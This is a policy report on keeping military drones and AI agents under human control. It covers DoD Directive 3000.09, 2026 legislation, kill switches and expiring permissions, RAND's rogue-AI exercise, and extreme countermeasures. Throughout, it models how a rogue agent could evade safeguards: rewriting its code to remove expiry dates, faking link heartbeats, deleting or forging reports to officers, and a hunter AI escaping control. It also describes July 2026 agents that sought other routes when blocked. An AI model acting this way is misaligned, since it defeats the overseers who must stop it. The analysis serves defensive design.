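The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. That version required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The department rewrote the directive in January 2023 and changed the description of this danger to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

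The 2023 wording is broader in that it covers interference without control, such as an enemy jamming a drone or corrupting its list of targets. But it is also narrower, because it drops the phrase "loss of control of the system", which several passages of the 2012 version used without mentioning who gained control. That phrase would cover an AI that stopped obeying its operators even if nobody had taken it over. The change probably had nothing to do with rogue AI. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on an official Pentagon site, that the core of the directive "remains unchanged".

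The 2023 version requires a weapon's hardware and software to have cybersecurity and "anti-tamper mechanisms", which make equipment hard to alter. These protections must be stronger where interference could cause more harm. Operators must have clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or request instructions from an operator. Before troops receive most kinds of new autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that it meets these requirements and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases.

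These duties do not guarantee a kill switch. A deactivation procedure may be a button that sends a stop command to the weapon's own software, which may be the part that has gone wrong. The directive also does not require the procedure to work after launch. It defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but officials may also approve autonomous weapons outside that class.

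The 2012 version had one more safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and lost communications, it could not choose new targets. The 2023 version has no such clause, but a weapon designed to choose new targets would count as autonomous and would usually need the senior officials' approval, which makes the omission less important.

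### Whether "parties" covers an AI

A "party" normally means a person or an organisation. The word makes little practical difference when an AI agent breaks in from outside, because engineers can protect a drone against forged commands without knowing who or what sent them.

An AI model that the armed forces have installed is authorised, so no unauthorised party is interfering when it picks the wrong target. The directive still covers this case under "failure", which includes any inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed". But designers who think of a rogue model as a failure will tend to prepare for a broken part, such as a sensor, rather than for a model that looks for another route when a safety check blocks it. The July agents looked for other routes when they were blocked.

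A larger gap is that the directive does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. The Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE hacking agents therefore appear to fall outside it. The NGC2 command network probably does too, although an AI there could influence which vehicles a weapon attacks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring command software under the directive's rules on testing and deactivation, but would require many more reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

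### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise it and required annual reviews after that. The public record does not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed, so the 2023 wording may be out of date. The memorandum also announced a classified annex, which may contain some of the new rules.

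The White House memorandum requires AI systems for national security to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". This suits a rogue model better than the language about unauthorised parties, because it applies whatever the cause of the problem. The memorandum's definition of incident response fits less well. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions and attacks, so an agent that completes its task well by forbidden means might not count as an incident.

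Another provision requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House has an obvious reason for this after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, since a supplier with its own off switch could withdraw a system during a war, or an enemy could break into the supplier and use the switch. But it was Anthropic that ended the 2025 espionage campaign's access to Claude, and OpenAI that shut down its own models in July 2026. If a military model runs on government servers and its developer cannot stop it, military staff have to be able to recognise the problem and act alone. The Pentagon could give developers a role in advance, such as advising on a shutdown that only an officer can order.

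U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. It would require ways for commanders or operators to intervene in or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control of a weapon that is jammed, spoofed or under attack. The fail-safe requirement is hard to meet for a remote drone, because jamming cuts off the person who would take manual control. The bill applies these requirements "when appropriate given system design", which could exempt the drones that are hardest to stop.

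Kelly's bill would also require the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to certify certain autonomous weapons before troops receive them. Each review would include an independent red-team test, and the weapon would need retesting after any significant software update. DOT&E may struggle to do this. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

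Adam Schiff followed on 8 June with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would require operators to have clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". It would also set limits on each weapon's targets, area and time of operation, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". The bill comes closer than any other American text from that month to treating a weapon's own software as a possible adversary.

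Schiff's bill would also restore the 2012 safeguard on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. Read strictly, it would forbid a jammed drone from attacking a tank that no operator had selected, which would remove much of the reason to buy an autonomous drone. On a looser reading, the drone could still attack if an operator had already approved tanks as a type of target.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar requirements for intervention, termination and manual control into its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would also create a record of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

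A stricter rule would help only if weapon programmes followed it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's auditors on Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons. Officials said the projects did not always follow the department's own guidelines closely.

### Locks, destruct charges and lost links

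Armed forces have decades of experience with devices that prevent their own weapons from being used. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, many of them stored on allied bases. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents it from arming without the right code. Engineers build the lock deep enough into the weapon that anyone trying to bypass it should ruin the weapon first.

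Later versions also lock up after a limited number of wrong codes. Suppose a code has six digits and the lock allows ten tries. An attacker who guesses at random has this chance of opening it:

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

A thousand copies of an AI agent would share the same ten tries, so persistence would not help them. But the link prevents only unauthorised use, and it has no further role once someone has entered the code and fired the weapon.

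Commanders tend to worry that a lock will stop them from using a weapon when they need it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. Those codes were separate from permissive action links, but people who fear being locked out have the same motive to weaken any kind of lock.

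Flight termination systems stop a vehicle in flight. Missile ranges use them to protect nearby towns during tests. A safety officer tracks the missile and sends a coded radio command if it leaves its permitted corridor. A dedicated onboard receiver with its own battery then sets off explosive charges. On a test drone, it may instead cut the engine or force the controls into a position that brings the aircraft down. Some newer systems store the corridor's limits on board and act without a radio command.

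Engineers have to test such a system on the vehicle it is supposed to stop. During the first full Starship test flight, in April 2023, the rocket held together for about 40 seconds after its destruct charges fired, according to Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX built it.

The United States fits destruct systems to the nuclear missiles it launches in tests but not to those it keeps ready for war. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed adding them to the latter, to give a president a last chance to undo an accidental or unauthorised launch. The main objection was that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the missiles in flight. The same objection applies to a remote kill switch on any weapon that has to work against a capable enemy.

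Most military drones already have a programmed routine for losing contact with their operators, called lost-link behaviour. The ground station and the drone exchange a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and the routine starts when the messages stop for long enough, by default ten seconds on the PX4 autopilot. In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and failed to follow its routine. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

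The Fire Scout's routine was part of the software that failed. A rogue agent in control of a drone's autopilot could skip the routine. An agent in control of the ground station could keep sending heartbeats, so the drone would never detect a problem and start the routine.

If every device fails, someone can still try to shoot the drone down. An American fighter shot down a Reaper over Afghanistan in September 2009 after the drone stopped responding to its crew and headed for the border. But in 1956, two Air Force interceptors fired 208 rockets at a runaway Navy target drone over southern California and all of them missed. The drone crashed in the desert when it ran out of fuel.

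### RAND's proposals for robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes a broader set of safeguards. It focuses on civilian machines, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and household robots, and explicitly excludes robots that an enemy state builds for war. Its threat model is still wider than the Pentagon's and includes a "rogue AGI agent" as well as criminals and hostile states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

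What worries them most is a flaw that many robots share. An attacker who found one could turn a great many useful machines against the people around them at once. They suggest the following measures as examples for further study:

- **Safe-shutdown receivers.** A radio signal could order a malfunctioning robot to shut down safely. Its first priority would be to avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then to reach a place where it can wait for repair. A drone cannot simply stop in mid-air, so it needs somewhere to land, or at worst to crash.
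- **A protected override channel.** Authorised people could always take control over an encrypted link. Apart from a few exceptions, the robot would receive no other wireless signals.
- **Wired-only updates.** A robot would accept new software only when it was at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
- **Limits on onboard AI.** Narrow software would drive the robot, and an AGI could not write or download new control software without a person's approval.

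Vermeer and colleagues also recommend giving a robot no more strength, speed or computing power than its job requires. Like an isolated field laptop, a machine whose processor cannot run a large model is less useful to a hostile AI. They admit that regulators would find such limits hard to check and that most have an economic cost.

The override channel would suit military drones fairly well, since armed forces already encrypt their command links. The other measures are harder to apply. Wired updates would stop an agent from sending corrupted software by radio, but the malware at Creech travelled on hard drives that people carried by hand. A compromised charging station could also infect every drone that used it. And armies at war want to update a drone's software quickly when the enemy changes its jamming, which is harder if each aircraft must return and plug in.

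Limits on onboard AI conflict with the trend in drone design, because jamming in Ukraine has led engineers to put more of the decisions on board. Some of RAND's other ideas would help an enemy. A beacon that announces each robot's position and status would reveal where a military drone is. An enemy who captured or copied a transmitter that warns robots to stay clear of places such as oil refineries could use it to protect a fuel depot from attack.

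### Ten minutes or one

A remote switch can stop a drone either when a command arrives, as flight termination does, or when permission to continue runs out. Jamming defeats the first kind by blocking the command. The second kind still works under jamming, because the drone stops if it receives no renewal, but an enemy can then bring down friendly drones by jamming them. Authentication does not solve this problem, because a missing signal looks the same whether the commander stopped sending it or a jammer blocked it.

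Suppose a drone flies at 120 km/h, or 2 km a minute, and headquarters keeps renewing its permission. If an intruder captures the drone just after a renewal, the distance it can still cover is its speed multiplied by the length of the permission:

- Ten-minute permission: 2 km × 10 = 20 km
- One-minute permission: 2 km × 1 = 2 km

The area within reach shrinks even faster, from about 1,260 square kilometres to about 13, because it depends on the square of the distance. A captured drone with a ten-minute permission might have a whole city within range, but with a one-minute permission it could probably reach only the ground it was already flying over.

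The price of the shorter permission is that one minute of jamming stops the friendly drones too. How often that happens depends on how long interruptions last. Suppose they average two minutes and are as likely to end in one second as in the next. The chance that an interruption outlasts the permission is then:

- Ten minutes: e^(−10/2) ≈ 0.7 per cent
- One minute: e^(−1/2) ≈ 61 per cent

With these invented figures, the shorter permission makes a captured drone far less dangerous but also makes a friendly drone nearly useless under jamming. The best length depends on where the drone flies. Over a city in peacetime, a commander can accept many lost flights to avoid one captured drone. A unit under attack might want permissions that last the whole flight.

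Designers can reduce this trade-off by giving separate permissions for flying and for releasing weapons. If the weapon permission lasts one minute and the flight permission lasts ten, a jammed drone loses its ability to attack but has time to fly home. A hijacked drone could still travel 20 km and crash into something, but it could release a bomb only within the first 2 km. Separate permissions don't help with small attack drones that carry an explosive into the target, because the aircraft is the weapon.

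The renewals must also come from somewhere other than the ground station that flies the drone. Otherwise, an agent that takes over the station can renew its own permission indefinitely.

Each device leaves a different weakness:

| Device | Under jamming | If an intruder has the codes | If hostile software runs the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock, opened before launch | Keeps working, but does nothing after launch | The intruder can unlock a weapon within reach | Holds if the lock is separate |
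| Stop command | The command may not arrive | The intruder can bring down friendly drones | Works if the receiver and cut-off are separate |
| Expiring permission | Friendly drones stop | The intruder can keep a captured drone going | Works if the timer and cut-off are separate |
| Lost-link routine | Starts as designed | The intruder can keep the link alive so that it never starts | The software can ignore it |

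A shutdown code is far more valuable to an intruder if it works on a whole fleet. If one code stops a thousand drones, an intruder who steals it can ground them all. Giving each drone its own code helps, unless the codes are all stored in one database, where an intruder could steal them together.

Armed forces could instead divide the authority to stop the fleet. Suppose three headquarters each have a 10 per cent chance of being under an intruder's control, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop the fleet, the chance that an intruder can do so is:

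1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

If two of the three have to agree, the chance falls to:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 2.8 per cent

The same rule still works if one headquarters is cut off. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being cut off when the fleet needs stopping, there is again only a 2.8 per cent chance that fewer than two can respond. However, two staffs take longer to agree than one officer takes to act. The calculation also fails if all three headquarters use the same vulnerable software.

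Expiry dates can also limit software that spreads through networks. Stuxnet's makers programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, which it could do without a link to them. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, which the Army wants to work in air-gapped systems, could not count on receiving a stop command there, so an expiry date would be one of the few practical limits. But unlike Stuxnet, an AI agent that can write software might rewrite its own code to remove an expiry date that interfered with its task, unless the check ran somewhere the agent could not reach.

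### Separate hardware, and the people who use it

A check that runs on its own hardware can be kept out of a rogue agent's reach. On a drone, this could be a small circuit with its own receiver, clock and battery, wired to cut power to the motor or the weapon's firing circuit. The autopilot would have no connection through which it could change the circuit's program, so a rogue agent in the autopilot, however capable, could not stop the circuit from cutting the power or probe its program for flaws.

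Such a circuit can also be simple enough to prove correct. The effort of a proof grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a switch with a specification a tenth as long as the seL4 kernel's would take about a hundredth of the work, or several weeks for one person. The proof would not cover physical faults in the circuit, which could cut the power by mistake. If that happened once in 1,000 flights, a force flying 500 missions a day would lose a drone every two days on average, and a unit short of drones would be tempted to disconnect the switch.

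Separate hardware protects the off switch from the drone's software, but the people who decide when to use it still rely on the command network to learn what the drones are doing. An agent on that network could keep them from using a working switch by deleting the reports that would alarm them, much as Stuxnet hid its sabotage from the operators at Natanz.

The agent could also use false reports to convince officers that their own drones had been hijacked. The officers might then ground the fleet themselves, with genuine codes and full authority. Requiring two headquarters to agree would not prevent this if both saw the same false reports.

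A faster switch would not have helped much in July either, because most of the delay came before anyone gave a halt order. OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of such an order.

Armed forces could adopt a partial remedy from missile ranges, where safety officers use other sources besides the missile's own reports and must protect the public even if that ruins the test. A small staff could receive its own radar or radio reports on the drones and use computers that AI agents cannot access. However, small drones are hard to track on radar, and in a battle the staff would also have to tell friendly drones from hostile ones. An automatic trigger, such as one that shuts a drone down when it leaves its geofence, avoids the delay of a human decision but, like the geofence itself, can fail if the drone receives a false position.

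Stopping the drones also leaves the agent on the network, where it still has its accounts and could turn to other systems. To stop the agent, someone would have to switch off the AI model itself. If the model runs on the headquarters' own servers, a soldier can do this by unplugging them, provided no copies are running elsewhere. But the headquarters would then have to work without the model, which would be especially hard if the model was helping it choose targets, as Claude did in the campaign against Iran. A commander in the middle of such a campaign would need strong evidence before switching the model off, and might wait too long for it.

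Kelly's bill contains a modest measure that would make it easier to decide to switch a system off. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets, assessing threats and carrying out attacks by hand, so that they could continue if an autonomous system became unavailable or unreliable. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft would also have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects such skills. Staff who have kept these skills can switch a model off on suspicion, work without it, and switch it back on if the suspicion proves wrong.

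## RAND's exercise on an attack by uncontrolled AI agents

A commander can decide to switch off one headquarters' model. But a president and a few advisers would have to decide how to respond if an AI agent had spread through computers in many countries and nobody yet knew it was an agent. RAND ran an exercise in 2025 to find out what such advisers would want to know and do. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues published the results that October in *Infinite Potential* (2025).

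### Two turns, one week apart

RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set in the near future, with technology and politics much as in 2025, so the players could not count on defences that did not yet exist.

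In the first turn, someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. The intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president.

A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

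Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former US officials, from departments including Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth group were current or former officials, while 9 of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

### Enemy or partner

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

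| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against an agent loose on the world's networks. They therefore prioritised attribution (finding out who is behind an attack) over almost everything else.

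The suspects could overlap. If a Chinese military unit released an agent to spy on foreign networks and then lost control of it, China would have caused the attack, and its engineers might also be the people best able to stop it. The players wanted ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Investigators may be able to learn from server records where an agent ran, but they would need its instructions to judge whether anyone intended the damage.

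After a week, RAND told its players the source of the attack, whereas in the July 2026 incident nobody could identify the culprit for eleven days. An attack as large as the one in RAND's exercise would leave more clues and involve far more investigators, but many of the clues would be on foreign computers whose owners might not cooperate.

In every run, the players worried about further attacks, and they said that uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses. The government would therefore face strong pressure to retaliate while it still knew little about the culprit.

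### Finding the machines to shut down

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could do it. They had no plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and switching them off. Private companies own most of the vehicles, drones and robots involved, and many come from abroad, so the government would need help from both the owners and foreign manufacturers. When players tried to decide what to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which includes industries such as energy and health care but no individual machines.

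Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, much as Vermeer and colleagues proposed for civilian robots. Others thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Opponents replied that vigilantes would also wreck equipment needed for the recovery, and the groups that discussed this reached no agreement. A resident would have no way to tell a hijacked drone from one soldiers were using to search for survivors.

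The players did identify some "no-regret" steps, worth taking whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command, control and communications
- isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

Better defences for military command networks would help against China, terrorists and AI agents, but armed forces cannot build them in a week. They can isolate a data centre much faster. However, if army units get their maps from that data centre, isolating it could cut off their access to the maps as effectively as an attack would.

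One group pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The president's orders and requests for help would then need another route. Players in all four runs also wanted backups for restoring critical infrastructure.

The exercise is fairly useful evidence of where officials would get stuck, because four different groups repeatedly had the same problem with attribution. It provides no evidence that such an attack is likely or possible, because RAND wrote the agents' success into the scenario and nobody tested whether an agent could take over a car, a factory or a drone. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion depends largely on how far RAND assumed the agents would spread. Steckler's point that most military equipment is offline also applies here.

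The groups were also small, and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Every player advised the American president, so the exercise did not show how Chinese leaders would react to the proposed moves. A real cabinet would have more than two hours and could draw on staff and secret intelligence.

### Why threats of retaliation fail

Deterrence by retaliation works on someone who compares the benefits of an attack with its likely cost. The expected cost is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, multiplied by the damage the punishment would do. Suppose a government values the gains from an attack at 50 and expects retaliation to cost it 100. If it sees an 80 per cent chance of punishment, the expected cost is:

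0.8 × 100 = 80

A government that expects to lose more than it gains from an attack will not attack. When a rogue AI agent attacks, as in July 2026, nobody has weighed the losses against the gains, and the agent has no cities or army to lose. Someone could in theory threaten the agent's goals, such as finishing its task, but nobody in RAND's scenario knew what those goals were. This was one reason the players wanted an analysis of the agent's motives and psychology.

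Rogue agents could also weaken deterrence against governments, because a government could attack and blame a runaway AI. If that excuse cut the chance of punishment to 30 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 30, below the gain of 50, making the attack worthwhile. Victims could respond by holding each government responsible for any agent from its territory. This would give governments a reason to supervise their AI companies, but it could also mean punishing a country for an accident. Under such a rule, the United States would have been responsible for the July 2026 intrusion.

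Threats would still have some use in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. But sending warships towards Taiwan as a warning looks much like preparing for war, which makes it harder to ask China for help.

### How a wrong guess could start a war

Suppose American officials at first think China and a rogue agent are equally likely culprits. Investigators then find code that resembles the work of a known Chinese hacking group. They estimate an 80 per cent chance of finding such code if China is responsible, and a 20 per cent chance if an agent is, since an agent can copy published code. The probability that China did it is now:

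(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent

A government might reasonably impose sanctions at that level of confidence. But if it went to war, it would have a one in five chance of attacking a country that had done nothing. The figures are invented, but they show how a clue that points strongly to one country can still leave a serious risk of error.

The attacks in RAND's scenario are worldwide, so Chinese power stations might fail in the same week that American forces mobilise. Chinese leaders could easily mistake the failures for the start of an American attack and put their own forces on alert. American leaders would then think the alert confirmed their suspicions. If the agents had also entered either side's command network, that side's officers might be working from altered maps and reports.

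Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has similarly warned that, amid existing mistrust, AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

Evidence that the same agents had attacked both countries would help break this cycle. Each government would have to show the other some of its damage early enough to break it.

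### A direct line to Beijing

Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI agent. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a similar channel. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent announced the proposal on 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

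President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but used the term "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI.

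The channel was still under development in November. Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models but gave no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

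The two governments will also have to decide which incidents count as serious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for analysing such incidents. If officials set the threshold at deaths or damage to infrastructure, the channel would not carry a warning about an incident like the July intrusion, which caused neither.

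If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI recognised the models as its own on 20 July. Bessent described notices about a country's own models, which would not help a victim that doesn't know whose model is attacking it. The notices also would not cover a model that someone has downloaded, altered and launched from a third country. The channel would be much more useful if a government could also use it to ask questions.

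The recipient also has to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose would have a strong motive to blame a runaway model. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed any damage, or if it includes information that helps to stop the agent. But that information might reveal how the sender's AI systems work, and armed forces would be especially reluctant to share details of a model they use for hacking.

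China and the United States have some experience with such arrangements. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, their armed forces discuss safety at sea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing dialogue informed by that agreement. They argued that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit.

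The maritime talks also show how fragile these arrangements are. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. One side might likewise refuse to answer an AI channel in a crisis, when it would be most valuable.

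### Three last resorts

In the second turn, players in every run wanted to counterattack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025) examined three of the more extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He considered them only for an AI that threatened catastrophe, and judged that none was likely to be reliable.

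Vermeer thought a counter-AI relatively more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI and remove it. The hunter could have the use of whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it had broken into. But tight human control might prevent the hunter from winning, and loosening that control enough for it to win might let it escape control too. An off switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

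On a military network, digital vermin would take processing power from the commander's applications as well as from the rogue AI. A hunter would need permission to delete software on command servers, and could mistakenly delete the program that tracks friendly units. Defenders might also struggle to tell the hunter from the agent it was hunting. The Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents raise some of the same problems, although the Army wants to use them against human enemies.

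Shutting down the internet could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has no central off switch. Its designers built it to route around failures, and much of it lies outside American control. A capable AI might find connections that remained. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI on every machine it had infected, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

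Vermeer lists military functions among those that depend on the internet. Isolated weapons would keep working if the internet were shut down, but armed forces also use the internet to reach suppliers, contractors and commercial cloud services. A shutdown could cut the long-distance links to some drones if those links share cables or equipment with the internet. It would also hamper the cyber defenders trying to remove the AI from military computers.

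The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which comes from a nuclear explosion in space and can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

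Even then, the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer notes that the construction of large data centres may shield them well. The pulse would probably do more harm to the power grid, which both the AI and people need. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate, causing a war even though correct attribution of the original attack had avoided one.

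The armed forces have hardened some critical command sites against such a pulse. Most small drones, commercial laptops and soldiers' tablets have no comparable protection, and many would be out in the open, where the pulse is strongest. At full strength it could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to damage small components. Satellites would also be at risk. Radiation from Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space in 1962, disabled several. The United States could therefore lose many of its own drones, and the satellite links to others, while the AI kept running in a well-shielded building.

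Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or dividing up a network, because their effects are not global. But he concluded that countries that had planned together could take many such measures at once, with less damage than a single global strike. For a military command network, that planning would include deciding which servers to unplug, who may give the order, and how to reach the allies who share its data if normal communications fail.
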